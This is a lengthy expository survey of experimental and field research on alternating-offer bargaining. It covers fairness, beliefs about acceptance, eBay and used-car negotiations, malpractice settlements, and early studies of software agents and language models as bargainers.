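In theory, the change in the discount factor should have raised the offer by 80 percentage points. It raised the average by 6 points in the first game and by 8 in the second, after the players had swapped roles and met new opponents. Güth and Tietz concluded that the theory had almost no predictive power. With the lower discount factor, offers moved away from the prediction and towards an even split as players gained experience. With the higher one, the prediction and the even split were both above the initial average offer, so the rise from 30 to 41 percent could have been a move towards either.

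Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel (1986), in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, found that the 1985 success depended on the number of rounds. They reproduced the two-round result and then ran longer games. Whatever the number of rounds, most first players offered the amount that would remain in round 2, which is the equilibrium offer only in a two-round game. If $5.00 shrinks to $2.50 in round 2 and $1.25 in round 3, a player who works back from round 3 offers $1.25, while one who treats round 2 as the last offers $2.50.

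Ochs and Roth (1989) varied the two players' discount factors separately. In their two-round games, subjects divided $30, played ten times against different opponents, and received the money from one randomly chosen game. In theory, only player 2's discount factor matters in these games, because player 1 would get nothing in round 2.

| Player 1's discount factor | Player 2's discount factor | Predicted offer | Result |
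|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | $12 | Offers converged to the prediction |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | $12 | Offers did not differ significantly from $15 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | $18 | Offers differed significantly from $15, except in the last game |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | $18 | Slightly lower than in the row above, probably by chance |

The second row casts doubt on the theory's apparent success in the first. Making player 1 more patient should have left her offer unchanged or perhaps lowered it, since she had less to lose from a refusal. Instead, offers rose to about half. A theory can therefore predict offers accurately for one pair of discount factors and still be wrong about why the players behave as they do.

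### Asking for less than the refused offer

Ochs and Roth found that many refusals in these experiments made no financial sense, because Player 2 then proposed a division that gave him less money than he had just refused. Economists call this a disadvantageous counter-offer. Ochs and Roth found the same pattern in data from earlier experiments, and Falk gives the figures.

| Experiment | Games | First offers refused | Refusals that were disadvantageous |
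|---|---|---|---|
| Güth and colleagues | 42 | 19% | 88% |
| Binmore, Shaked and Sutton | 81 | 15% | 75% |
| Neelin and colleagues | 165 | 14% | 65% |
| Ochs and Roth | 760 | 16% | 81% |

Güth's game had no second round, so a responder who refused got nothing, and every refusal of a positive amount counts as disadvantageous. The percentages for Binmore, Shaked and Sutton come from only about 12 refusals.

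Overconfidence can't explain these refusals in a two-round game, because player 2 would be worse off refusing even if he were certain that player 1 would accept his counter-offer. Confidence may explain some of the other refusals, but those are the minority in all four experiments.

Player 2's refusal makes more sense if he also cares how much player 1 gets. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and player 1 offers him 30 of 100 pence. If he refuses and they split the remaining 50 pence evenly, each gets 25, so he loses 5 pence and player 1 loses 45. Ochs and Roth suggested that such motives, which the experimenters didn't control, could also explain why the earlier teams had reached contradictory conclusions.

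*Gaming with Fairness*, by Zwick and Mak, summarises the view that bargainers dislike being treated unfairly but aren't trying to be fair to each other. Kahn and Murnighan shared this view in a 1993 study. Each player looks for the smallest offer the other will accept, and the two may disagree about what that is because each judges fairness from their own position.

A responder's acceptance threshold depends partly on how much he dislikes an unequal split, which the proposer can't see. The proposer therefore faces the same gamble as the responder in the earlier theory. Falk treats this hidden dislike as a form of incomplete information about the opponent, which would explain why responders refuse so many first offers.

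Some responders refuse low offers even when the stakes are high. Falk reports an experiment by Hoffman, McCabe and Smith in which some responders with $100 at stake refused as much as $30. In Indonesia, where average income was about $670 a year, Lisa Cameron had subjects divide sums of up to $100. As the stakes rose, more offers approached an even split, and responders refused as readily as they had at lower stakes.

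### Games with no fixed last round

A game that might go on indefinitely is a closer test of Rubinstein's theorem. Amnon Rapoport, Eythan Weg, Rami Zwick and colleagues ran a series of experiments with such games, which Zwick and Mak review. In the first experiment by Weg and colleagues (1990), subjects divided 60 Israeli shekels, and each subject played with different pairs of discount factors. A second experiment used much lower discount factors.

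| Player 1's discount factor | Player 2's discount factor | Predicted share for player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 91% |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 18% |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 91% |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 86% |
| 0.17 | 0.50 | 55% |

Within each experiment, player 1 should get the most when she is more patient than player 2 and the least when she is less patient. The average final offers had the opposite order. Subjects didn't move towards the prediction as they gained experience, and they often made disadvantageous counter-offers.

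The results fitted a model in which players try to take home equal amounts of money. This goal can produce the reversed order whenever the players settle late. If they settle in round 2 with discount factors of 0.90 for player 1 and 0.50 for player 2, player 2's share has lost more of its value, so equal payoffs require giving player 1 only 36 percent. If the discount factors are exchanged, she gets 64 percent. Zwick and colleagues found similar behaviour in 1992 when they replaced discounting with a chance that the game would end after each refusal. A greater tolerance of delay or breakdown therefore didn't give a player the predicted advantage.

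Fixed costs gave almost the opposite result. Rapoport and colleagues (1990) had subjects divide 30 shekels, with each refusal costing one player 0.1 shekels and the other 2.5. The theory predicts that the low-cost player gets everything, or all but 0.1 shekels if the other player proposes first. Zwick and Mak report that low-cost players generally got the predicted share once they had some experience. Many asked for the whole sum, and some high-cost players offered it. A second experiment with costs of 0.2 and 3 shekels gave similar results.

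Zwick and Mak attribute the difference to what the weaker player can achieve by refusing offers. If both players discount, he can keep refusing until the sum is nearly worthless, which leaves the two almost equal. With fixed costs, he can't make the outcome fairer by holding out, because each refusal puts him further behind. After four refusals at the costs above, he has lost 10 shekels and his opponent has lost 0.4.

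Weg and Zwick (1994) then had subjects divide $20, with each refusal costing one player $2.00 and the other $0.10. In half of the games a player could quit, in which case both got nothing and still owed the costs they had already run up. The theory predicts the same split with or without this option, because the threat to quit isn't credible. The table shows the results of each subject's third game as first mover.

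| | No option to quit | Option to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Opening demand that a quarter of low-cost first movers reached or exceeded | $18 | $14 |
| Games in which the low-cost player got at least 80%, when that player moved first | 59% | 0% |
| Games in which the low-cost player got at least 80%, when the other player moved first | 28% | 11% |

High-cost players quit in only 4 of 108 games, so their low-cost opponents were responding to a threat they had rarely or never seen anyone carry out. Their response is consistent with having become less confident that an extreme demand would succeed, but they may also have felt less entitled to make one. The experiment did not measure their beliefs, so it can't separate these explanations.

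If responders refuse offers in order to resist unfairness, they should refuse less often when refusing costs them more. Zwick and Chen (1999) tested this by having players bargain over HK$50 in a limited number of rounds. Each refusal cost one player HK$0.5, 2 or 5, and the other HK$10, 13 or 14.5. In theory, all that matters is which player has the lower cost, and that player gets at least 90 percent of the money. But the size of the costs also affected how subjects played. High-cost players made fewer disadvantageous counter-offers when a refusal cost them more, and made more when it cost their opponents more. Zwick and Mak conclude that people demand less fairness when it costs them more.

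In the same experiment, a first mover whose demand was refused was more likely to ask for less in the next game if her own cost was high, and less likely to if her opponent's was high. With experience, low-cost players didn't lower their opening demands on average, but high-cost players made fewer disadvantageous counter-offers. The high-cost players therefore did most of the adjusting, by learning to accept unequal splits.

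Zwick and Mak also propose that people resist an advantage that comes from the rules, such as the right to make the only offer, more than one that comes from a player's own characteristics, such as a low cost of waiting. This would help explain why the proposer in an ultimatum game gets less than a low-cost player in a game with no last round. But patience is also a player's own characteristic, and subjects resisted that advantage in the experiments with discounting. Zwick and Mak therefore add the condition that the weaker player cannot remove the inequality on his own. They formed these principles largely to explain results they already knew, so new experiments would be a stronger test.

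### How experience changes expectations

Since the 1980s, Binmore and his coauthors have argued that subjects arrive with habits of fair division and give them up only when those habits work badly. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson (2007), in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, tested this with players who had unequal discount factors. According to Zwick and Mak, subjects first played against opponents they knew were robots. Each group's robots were programmed to settle on an equal division, the most efficient outcome or some other obvious point. When the subjects then played each other, they began with what they had practised and gradually moved to a Nash equilibrium.

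A simple rule predicted fairly well whether a subject's opening proposal would be above or below the last agreement. Under this rule, players make the best offer they can based only on what has just happened. Suppose the last deal was an even split, player 2's discount factor is 0.8, and he expects another even split if he refuses. Half the surplus a round later is worth 0.4 to him now, so player 1 should demand 0.6. If she gets it, that deal becomes the starting point for the next game. Players who reason like this can approach Rubinstein's split without working out the whole game.

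The model could explain how far opening proposals moved only if it also included a tendency to refuse unequal offers. The experiment thus suggests that learning plays a role, but it doesn't show that experience eliminates concern for fairness. In a comment published with the experiment, Rubinstein wrote that he had never thought his model was meant to predict behaviour.

### Limited foresight or concern for fairness

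A proposer who offers too much may be trying to be fair, or may not have worked out how little the responder should accept. The offer looks the same in both cases. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (1998), Johnson, Camerer and colleagues separated the two explanations by recording what subjects looked at before deciding.

The experiments used three-round games like the one in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (Camerer and Johnson, 1993). The players divide about $5.00 in round 1, $2.50 in round 2 and $1.25 in round 3. The earlier example used the same amounts, so the equilibrium opening offer is again $1.25.

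The computer hid the three amounts in boxes, and a subject could open only one box at a time. The amounts changed slightly from game to game, so subjects couldn't rely on memory. A subject using backward induction would need to open the round 3 box and would naturally open it first.

Most subjects did not look up the amounts in the way backward induction requires. In *Look-ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul*, Crawford (2006) reports that they spent 60 to 75 percent of their looking time on the round 1 amount and only 5 to 10 percent on the round 3 amount, and that they usually moved from earlier rounds to later ones. Ten percent never opened the round 3 box, and 19 percent never opened the round 2 box. These subjects can't have been using backward induction, whatever they thought about fairness. Those who looked ahead more tended to make or accept offers closer to the equilibrium, though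 the relationship was weak.

The experimenters then had some subjects play against a computer instead, telling them that it would play the equilibrium strategy. After four games, these subjects received training in backward induction and continued against the computer.

| Player 1's opponent | Average offer |
|---|---|
| Another untrained subject | $2.11 |
| Computer, before training | $1.84 |
| Computer, after training | $1.22 |

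Offers to people were $0.86 above the equilibrium. Replacing the recipient with a computer reduced this excess by $0.27, and training eliminated the rest. Johnson and colleagues concluded that limited computation caused most of the departure from equilibrium and fairness caused some of it. Crawford (2015), in *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, attributes roughly half of the departure to each cause.

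The $0.27 is hard to attribute to fairness alone. Crawford points out that playing against a computer removes uncertainty about the opponent as well as social motives such as fairness. Subjects know that a computer won't refuse a low offer out of anger, so some of the $0.27 may be money they offered other people to make a refusal less likely.

The untrained subjects' remaining mistake can also be described in terms of their beliefs about acceptance. A proposer who offers the computer $1.84 has either not thought about its threshold or overestimated it. The computer accepts, so, like the timid player in the earlier example, she never learns that $1.25 would have been enough.

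In the published version, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), trained subjects also bargained with untrained ones, and offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11. A proposer who knows the theory still doesn't know what an opponent who hasn't learned it will accept.

### Bargaining without fixed turns

If people can talk freely, a shared idea of fairness may help each person guess what the other will accept. Alvin Roth and colleagues studied this in experiments that Crawford (2013) reviews in *Behavioural Economics*. Two subjects at separate terminals had a limited time to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets. They could send messages and make proposals whenever they liked. Each ticket gave its owner a 1 percent chance of winning a prize, which was typically $20 for one subject and $5 for the other. If they didn't agree in time, neither received any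 tickets.

When each subject knew only their own prize, nearly all pairs divided the tickets evenly. When both knew both prizes, they could also see it as fair to equalise their expected winnings, which would give 80 tickets to the subject with the $5 prize. That subject received roughly 65 tickets on average, about halfway between the two divisions, and agreements varied much more than in the first case.

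In a third experiment, subjects could reveal information about the prizes. Those with the $20 prize who knew both amounts usually kept their own prize secret, so an even division of the tickets was the only rule both players could apply. Many of the $5 subjects suspected that an even division was unfair to them, but most accepted it, so subjects didn't simply follow whichever idea seemed fairest.

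Between 8 and 33 percent of pairs failed to agree, depending on the treatment. Pairs failed most often when both players knew enough to apply more than one rule, or when they weren't sure what the other knew. Crawford explains these results with Schelling's observation that a bargainer is "guided mainly by what he expects the other to accept or insist on". Two people can know exactly what is at stake and still fail to agree because each expects the other to accept a different idea of fairness.

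### Generosity and fear of refusal

The economist Charles Manski has argued that choices alone don't reveal a proposer's preferences, because they also depend on what the proposer expects. Suppose a proposer has $10 and offers half. She may like equal splits, or she may care only about her own money but think that an offer of $3 has a 60 percent chance of acceptance. Offering $3 would then bring her $4.20 on average, less than the $5 she can keep by offering half.

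An economist who uses the true acceptance rate instead of the proposer's own estimate can misjudge why she made her offer. If responders actually accept $3 four times out of five, that offer earns her $5.60 on average. The economist would infer that she gave up $0.60 to be fair, when she had underestimated how often responders would accept $3.

One way around the problem is to change the rules so that fear of refusal no longer matters, and Falk describes several experiments that do this. In the dictator game, the other player cannot refuse the proposer's division. Forsythe and colleagues found that when the money was real, offers were much lower than in the ultimatum game, and the most common offer was nothing. But a fair number of people still gave about half, so some proposers are generous.

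Bolton and Zwick used a game in which a responder who refuses an offer loses his own share but leaves the proposer's intact. By the last five games, every proposer made the lowest offer that the theory predicts. This suggests that responders get good offers in the ordinary ultimatum game largely because they can punish bad ones.

Proposers also seem to learn what responders in their own group will accept. Roth and colleagues ran an ultimatum game in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo, and in the first game the most common offer in all four cities was half. By the tenth game, it was still half in Ljubljana and Pittsburgh, but had fallen to 40 percent in Jerusalem and to between 40 and 45 percent in Tokyo. Responders in Jerusalem were the most willing to accept any given low offer, followed by those in Tokyo. Proposers made lower offers where responders were more accepting, so the lower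 offers don't show that these proposers were less generous.

A more direct solution is to ask proposers what they expect. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) did this with a large representative sample of the Dutch population in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*. Proposers in an ultimatum game stated the probability that responders would accept various offers. The economists then estimated preferences twice, once using these stated probabilities and once assuming that proposers knew the true acceptance rates.

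Even in this simple game, the version with stated beliefs predicted behaviour much better than the version that assumed proposers know the true odds of acceptance. This held both for the subjects used in the estimation and for others. The estimates with stated beliefs also indicated that people differ widely in how much they dislike inequality, and that young and highly educated subjects mind it less.

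But the ultimatum game has only one round, so these probabilities leave out the continuation value, which a proposer in an alternating-offer game would also have to estimate.

### Self-serving forecasts

Wrong beliefs are more damaging when both sides err in their own favour. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews evidence of this. In its main experiments, pairs of subjects played the plaintiff and the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both read the same documents from a real case and knew that a judge had already decided on an award. They had 30 minutes to settle, and their legal costs rose as they bargained. If they didn't settle, the judge's award applied.

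Before negotiating, subjects privately guessed the award and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Plaintiffs in the first experiment still guessed about $14,500 more than defendants. They also gave higher figures for a fair settlement. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle.

That relationship alone doesn't show that biased forecasts cause impasse, since stubborn people might both guess badly and bargain badly. A second experiment therefore varied when subjects learned their roles. When they knew their role before reading the documents, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it only after reading and making their guesses. The documents and the money at stake were the same, so the difference came from whether subjects had a side to favour when they read the evidence.

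Real litigants usually know which side they are on, so the researchers also looked for remedies that could work after that point. Telling subjects about the bias didn't help. They came to expect it in their opponents but not in themselves, a pattern Yildiz cites in support of his models of open disagreement. But asking subjects to list the weaknesses of their own case reduced the share of failed negotiations from 35 to 4 percent.

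These subjects predicted what a judge would award, as in Landes and Posner's lawsuit model, not what the other side would accept. But their conflicting ideas of a fair settlement could also affect their beliefs about what the other side would accept, since a plaintiff who thinks $50,000 is obviously fair may expect the defendant to think so too.

### Measuring beliefs over several rounds

Few experiments, even since 2020, have measured how likely bargainers think acceptance is throughout a game of alternating offers, or changed those beliefs to test their effect. Recent work still uses single-round games. Chlass and Miettinen, for example, let players commit themselves before an ultimatum game. The responder states the lowest acceptable offer at the same time as the proposer makes one, so the experiment records an acceptance threshold even when the offer is well above it.

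The same method could test the rule for accepting or countering if an experimenter used it in every round and also asked the other player to guess the threshold. One group could first see the thresholds of generous opponents, and another group could see those of tough ones. Both groups would then bargain with opponents from the same pool, under the same discount factors. If the first group demanded more and refused more offers, the difference would come from their beliefs, since concern for fairness should be equally common in both groups.

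## Evidence from real negotiations

Outside the laboratory, economists cannot directly observe how large the surplus is or how much each side loses by waiting. For a long time most records gave only the final price, but some marketplaces, auction houses and insurers now keep every offer and reply.

### Haggling on eBay

On eBay's Best Offer platform, a seller posts a price and a buyer can pay it or offer less. Whoever receives an offer has 48 hours to accept, decline or counter. Buyer and seller take turns much as in Rubinstein's model, but each can make at most three offers, so there is a last round. Neither side knows the other's limit, and both may be able to trade with someone else.

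Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied negotiations over more than 25 million eBay listings. A third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as the full-information model predicts. Most of the others ended in a later deal or no deal. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, examined almost 7 million eBay negotiations with at least three offers, counting the posted price as the first. Only 29 percent led to a sale.

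The failures don't fit the full-information model, because a buyer who would pay at most $80 wouldn't start haggling with a seller he knew wanted at least $90. The immediate deals fit both that model and models with private information, such as the earlier one in which an impatient player 2 accepted the opening demand.

The eBay study also found that more patient buyers paid lower prices and that experienced traders got more of the surplus, according to the summary in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026). The finding on patience agrees with Rubinstein's theorem, whereas patience brought no such advantage in the laboratory games with discounting. Experience has no role in the theorem, since its players make no mistakes to learn from. Experienced traders may do better because they have learned what others will accept,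 or because good bargainers are more likely to keep trading.

Backus and colleagues also found three patterns that they couldn't explain with existing models. The two sides tend to make gradual concessions in response to each other's. Some negotiators give up only after several rounds. Traders also like to make and accept offers halfway between the previous two. Zeuthen's principle can produce gradual concessions, but every negotiation in Dias and Vetschera's simulations ended in a deal.

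### Splitting the difference

Suppose a seller asks for $200, the buyer offers $160, and the seller comes down to $180. She has conceded half of the $40 gap. Keniston and colleagues calculated this fraction for seven kinds of negotiation, using only negotiations with at least three offers.

| Negotiation | Number | Ended in a deal | Average share of the gap conceded in the third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
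| eBay | 6,976,776 | 29% | 42% |
| Injury claims against a US insurer | 74,356 | 94% | 29% |
| Import tariffs, 1950–51 | 44,048 | 8% | 44% |
| Wholesale used cars in the US | 21,734 | 59% | 39% |
| Auto rickshaw rides in Jaipur | 2,058 | 39% | 28% |
| Spanish television game show | 204 | 91% | 32% |
| Houses in Colorado | 176 | 73% | 71% |

The housing figure compares a buyer's second offer with the same buyer's first offer and the list price, because home sellers rarely make counter-offers. For tariffs, the first two "offers" are a tariff of zero and the existing tariff. In most settings people conceded less than half of the gap on average, but conceding exactly half was unusually common in all seven.

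The other side was also more likely to accept an even split than an offer slightly better for them. In the earlier examples, a more generous offer was always at least as likely to succeed. Here, if $180 is the even split, the seller may have a better chance with $180 than with $178, perhaps because the buyer sees $180 as a natural place to stop and $178 as a step towards a lower price. The published version, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (2024), reports that even splits also make the other side less likely to walk away.

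A price halfway between two offers may not divide the surplus evenly. If the seller would have taken as little as $100 and the buyer would have paid up to $190, a price of $180, halfway between their offers, gives the seller $80 of the surplus and the buyer $10. Rubinstein's full-information game can't produce a compromise between two offers, because the players agree on the first offer.

Keniston and colleagues show that rational players with private information can split the difference. In their model, the object's value to each side is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.9, their formulas give an opening price of 0.355. A buyer who values the object above 0.5 pays that price, one who values it below 0.323 leaves, and one who values it between 0.323 and 0.5 offers 0.323. The seller accepts that offer if the object is worth less than 0.25 to her, proposes the midpoint,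 0.339, if it is worth between 0.25 and 0.339, and quits if it is worth more.

A buyer who values the object at exactly 0.5 is indifferent between paying 0.355 and countering with 0.323, which he correctly believes has a 70 percent chance of acceptance. But this equilibrium depends on players inferring from any unexpected offer that whoever made it is as eager to trade as possible. The game has many other equilibria in which nobody splits the difference, so splitting the difference is consistent with the theory but not predicted by it.

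A norm of fairness may explain why negotiators so often split the difference. Suppose a seller asks for $100 and the buyer refuses and offers $50. A buyer who valued the object above $100 might have accepted, so the seller may treat $100 as the most the buyer could be willing to pay. By the same reasoning, if the seller refuses $50, the buyer may treat $50 as the least she could be willing to take. A price of $75 then seems to divide the largest possible surplus evenly.

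If both sides expect to meet halfway, they expect the same settlement and have less reason to hold out. The norm also rewards extreme offers. If the buyer offers $50, a seller who opens at $120 instead of $100 moves the midpoint from $75 to $85. Sellers are less willing to split the difference after an extremely low offer, which gives some protection against this tactic.

### Used cars

To find out how many worthwhile deals people miss, we need to know what the object is worth to each side. Larsen (2020) estimated these values in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, using about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars at six American auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The buyers were car dealers, and the sellers were other dealers or large owners such as banks and rental companies.

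Each attempted sale began with an auction. If the highest bid was below the seller's secret reserve price, the highest bidder could bargain with the seller through the auction house, usually by telephone. The seller could accept the bid, end the talks or ask for more. If she asked for more, the auction house called the bidder, and the two sides continued to take turns, typically with two or three hours between calls.

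Bidders in this kind of auction should stay in until the price reaches what the car is worth to them, so Larsen could infer the distribution of their valuations from auction prices. For sellers, Larsen used the first reply to a bid to put bounds on the distribution. A seller who accepts $6,000 values the car at no more than that, and one who ends the talks values it at no less. A seller who asks for more could value it above or below $6,000. Suppose that 60 percent of sellers accept a bid of $6,000, 15 percent end the talks and 25 percent ask for more. Then between 60 and 85 percent of sellers value the car below $6,000. In Larsen's data, the range was 56 to 80 percent for bids $1,000 below what a car's features would predict.

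This method assumes that sellers' valuations are unrelated to the bids after controlling for the car's characteristics. But it needs no assumption about what a seller thinks the buyer will accept, because ending the talks when the bid is above her valuation would be a mistake whatever she believed.

About 35 percent of the negotiations failed. In roughly half or more of these failures, or 17 to 24 percent of all negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Larsen estimates that the negotiations lost 12 to 23 percent of the possible gains from trade.

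The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that some losses are unavoidable when both sides have private information. For cars sold by dealers, Larsen calculated that this unavoidable loss would be only $9 to $59 per negotiation under the best possible procedure. The actual loss was $422 to $1,139. Larsen suggests that the players may be in an inefficient equilibrium, that alternating offers may work badly here, or that the ideal procedure may be too complicated to use. Larsen's model assumes that players know the correct odds, so the estimates don't show whether misplaced confidence contributed to the loss.

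Asking for more was risky in Larsen's data. Dealers answered the highest bid with a counter-offer 19,583 times. Buyers accepted 9 percent of these immediately and walked away from 66 percent. Counting later rounds, 23 percent led to a sale, at an average price about $380 above the bid. At these odds, countering was better than accepting the bid only if the bid was less than about $110 above the seller's valuation. Many of these sellers may have been overconfident, or the bids may have been so close to their valuations that they had little to lose.

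Some negotiation failures seem to depend on more than valuations. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang compared employees who relayed offers by telephone. High performers were 22 percent more likely to close a deal than low performers, mainly because they helped people agree faster. If the high performers weren't given easier cases, better communication can close some deals that would otherwise fail.

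Larsen and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, measured each side's payoff as a fraction of what it would get if it could make a single final offer. By this measure, buyers and sellers had similar bargaining power on average, but sellers had much more when they were manufacturers or when many buyers were competing. The result for competing buyers fits the eBay finding that better outside options improve a trader's outcome.

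### Optimism about malpractice verdicts

Larsen estimated valuations and assumed that the bargainers' beliefs were correct, whereas Antonio Merlo and Xun Tang estimated the beliefs of patients and doctors in malpractice disputes. Their slides, *Bargaining with Optimism* (2016), cover 8,765 cases filed in Florida between 1978 and 1998. State law requires the two sides to attend a settlement conference before any trial.

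In the model, the doctor makes one offer at this conference, and the patient either accepts it or goes to trial. Let q be the patient's estimate of the chance that the patient will win, and r the doctor's estimate of the chance that the doctor will win. The compensation at stake is C, and a trial would cost the doctor K. As in Landes and Posner's lawsuit model, the two sides settle unless their optimism outweighs the cost of a trial. If we ignore discounting, the condition for a settlement is

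(q + r − 1) × C ≤ K

The term in brackets is their optimism, as Yildiz measures it.

The doctor offers the least the patient will accept, so comparing settlements with court awards indicates how confident patients are. The proportion of cases that fail to settle then indicates how optimistic the two sides are together. The wait before a trial affects both figures, but the records don't give the dates reliably, so Merlo and Tang don't use the timing of settlements. Instead, they assume that cases filed in the same county and month faced the same wait, and infer its effect from how outcomes vary together within these groups.

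| Severity of injury | Patients' average estimate of their chance of winning | Doctors' average estimate of their chance of winning | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45.7% | 57.6% | 3.3 points |
| Medium | 55.8% | 46.6% | 2.4 points |
| High | 88.4% | 16.1% | 4.5 points |
| Death | 90.5% | 12.2% | 2.7 points |

Average optimism is small, but it varies between cases, and in the model only the more optimistic pairs go to trial. About 18 percent of cases didn't settle. Merlo and Tang report in the abstract of their published article that optimism falls as injuries become more severe, although these earlier estimates don't fall steadily with severity.

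If neither side were too optimistic, q and r would add up to 1, and the left side of the condition would be 0. Every case would then settle, because a trial is costly. Optimism is the model's only explanation for trials. In the 2016 version, Merlo and Tang also used a distribution of beliefs in which q + r is always above 1, so their estimates had to show some optimism, and the data determined only how much.

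The published study uses the model to predict the effects of capping compensation. If $400,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the doctor $20,000, a $250,000 cap would raise the optimism needed to prevent a settlement from 5 to 8 percentage points. With the cap, more cases would settle, and the settlements would be smaller.

According to Rice University's *Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?* (2019), patients and doctors in the published study of 6,405 cases made the same mistake about specialist board certification. Patients thought they were more likely to win against certified doctors, and certified doctors were more pessimistic than other doctors. Courts actually found for patients more often when the doctor wasn't certified, though in the 2016 version of the study this difference could have been due to chance.

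A shared mistake like this needn't prevent a deal. If both sides overestimate the patient's chance by 10 points, q rises and r falls by the same amount, so they still settle, but the doctor pays more. Yet certified doctors settled less often than uncertified doctors at every level of severity. For minor injuries, certified doctors settled 71 percent of cases and uncertified doctors settled 81 percent. Perhaps certified doctors cared more about their reputations, a factor the model doesn't include.

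The estimates imply that, for fatal injuries, both sides put the patient's chance of winning in court at around 90 percent on average. Yet across all injuries, patients won fewer than a quarter of the cases that went to court. Both sides may have misjudged the courts, or the strongest cases may have settled. Doctors may also have paid generously to avoid publicity, in which case the estimates would overstate how likely they thought the patient was to win.

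### Inferring confidence from offers

Sellers on eBay can leave the same bargaining record for different reasons. Suppose a seller asks for $100, a buyer offers $80, the seller asks for $100 again and the buyer leaves. She may value the object at $95, she may value it at only $60 but feel sure that the buyer will pay $100, or she may simply refuse to lower her prices.

Send and Serena (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining*, searched millions of eBay negotiations for sellers who repeated their price. Sellers who had done so before were more likely to do it again. This might mean they were stubborn, like the players Abreu and Gul added to Rubinstein's game, but lasting optimism or consistently high valuations could produce the same pattern. Sellers were also more likely to repeat their price when the buyer's counter-offer was very generous or very low. A generous offer may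 make a seller more confident, while a low one may annoy her or convince her that no deal is possible.

Larsen's estimates can also miss overconfidence, because a seller's valuation includes what she expects to get by trying to sell the car later. Suppose she refuses $6,500 because she expects $7,000 next week, when the car will bring only $6,000. Her estimated valuation is close to $7,000, so the failed negotiation doesn't count as a missed deal. Merlo and Tang's model has the opposite limitation. It leaves out private information, so it would count any trial caused by private information as a result of optimism.

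The timing of deals could in principle help separate optimism from private information as explanations for delay. Yildiz points out that both sides know from the start that they will wait in the models of optimism about bargaining power. With private information, delay is only possible, and usually some type of bargainer settles at once. But a large set of records may mix optimistic pairs with realistic ones, which would also produce both immediate and late deals.

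Changes in the rules can provide better evidence. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one of the two sides' offers, while in ordinary arbitration the arbitrator can choose any figure. More pairs settle before arbitration under the final-offer rule, and Yildiz cites an argument by Henry Farber and Max Bazerman that optimism alone can't explain this.

Litigants occasionally sign high-low agreements, which reveal more about their beliefs. They go to trial but agree beforehand that the defendant will pay one amount if the plaintiff wins and a smaller amount otherwise. In work that Yildiz reviews, Prescott, Spier and Yoon show that this can suit two optimistic litigants who dislike risk. The trial lets them bet on their different expectations, and the agreement limits what either can lose. Stubbornness is a less convincing explanation because the two sides have already agreed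 on both payments.

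## Experiments with software agents and language models

A program can play thousands of bargaining games, and its programmer can read or change its rule for accepting offers. Language models are harder to study because nobody wrote such a rule for them. Researchers have to infer a model's expectations from its offers, replies or written reasons.

### Programs that estimate the chance of acceptance

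Computer scientists wrote negotiation programs long before language models existed. Tim Baarslag and colleagues compared many of them in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, where programs with fixed preferences bargain over several issues at once. *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information*, by Baarslag and Koen Hindriks, treats acceptance as a stopping problem, in which the program decides when to take the current offer.

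An earlier example used an opponent whose offers are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. If waiting is worth v with some number of offers still to come, one more offer raises its value to (1 + v²)/2. The program accepts the extra offer if it beats v, which happens with probability 1 − v and yields (1 + v)/2 on average. Otherwise it keeps waiting, which is worth v. The program should therefore hold out for at least 0.5 when one offer is still to come, 0.742 when there are four and 0.861 when there are ten.

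This rule only covers replies. To choose its own offers, a program also needs an acceptance belief, like the one in the accept-or-counter rule. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a program for a game in which three players trade coloured chips. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player's private value for any other colour is equally likely to be anything from $0.10 to $1.00.

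Suppose the program values blue chips at $0.20 each and offers to sell five of them to either of the other players. If it asks for four green chips, it estimates an 89 percent chance of a sale and would gain $1.00, for an average of $0.89. If it asks for seven, the estimated chance falls to 56 percent but the gain rises to $2.50, for an average of $1.39. Seven is the best price despite the 44 percent chance of refusal. After a refusal, the program rules out every valuation at which the other players would have accepted.

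Groups of these programs captured 74 to 80 percent of the highest possible gains, even though they often refused each other's proposals. In the version with three colours, groups of people captured 59 percent and groups of language models from 2024 captured 62 percent. Frequent refusals did not therefore indicate bad judgment. But the program is designed on the assumption that others accept any trade that benefits them, and it never played against people, who might refuse a trade they thought unfair.

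### Inferring patience from prices

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, an early experiment with language models, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over the price of an item. The instructions described patience in words, without discount factors. In the part closest to Rubinstein's model, both agents knew the seller's cost, which was $1,000, and the item's value to the buyer, which varied from $1,000 to $2,900.

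In Rubinstein's formula, the seller's share of the surplus depends only on the two discount factors, so it should be the same however large the surplus is. When the item was worth at least $2,000 to the buyer, the share was roughly constant, as predicted. An agent that always asked for the same fraction, whatever the discount factors, would also produce this result.

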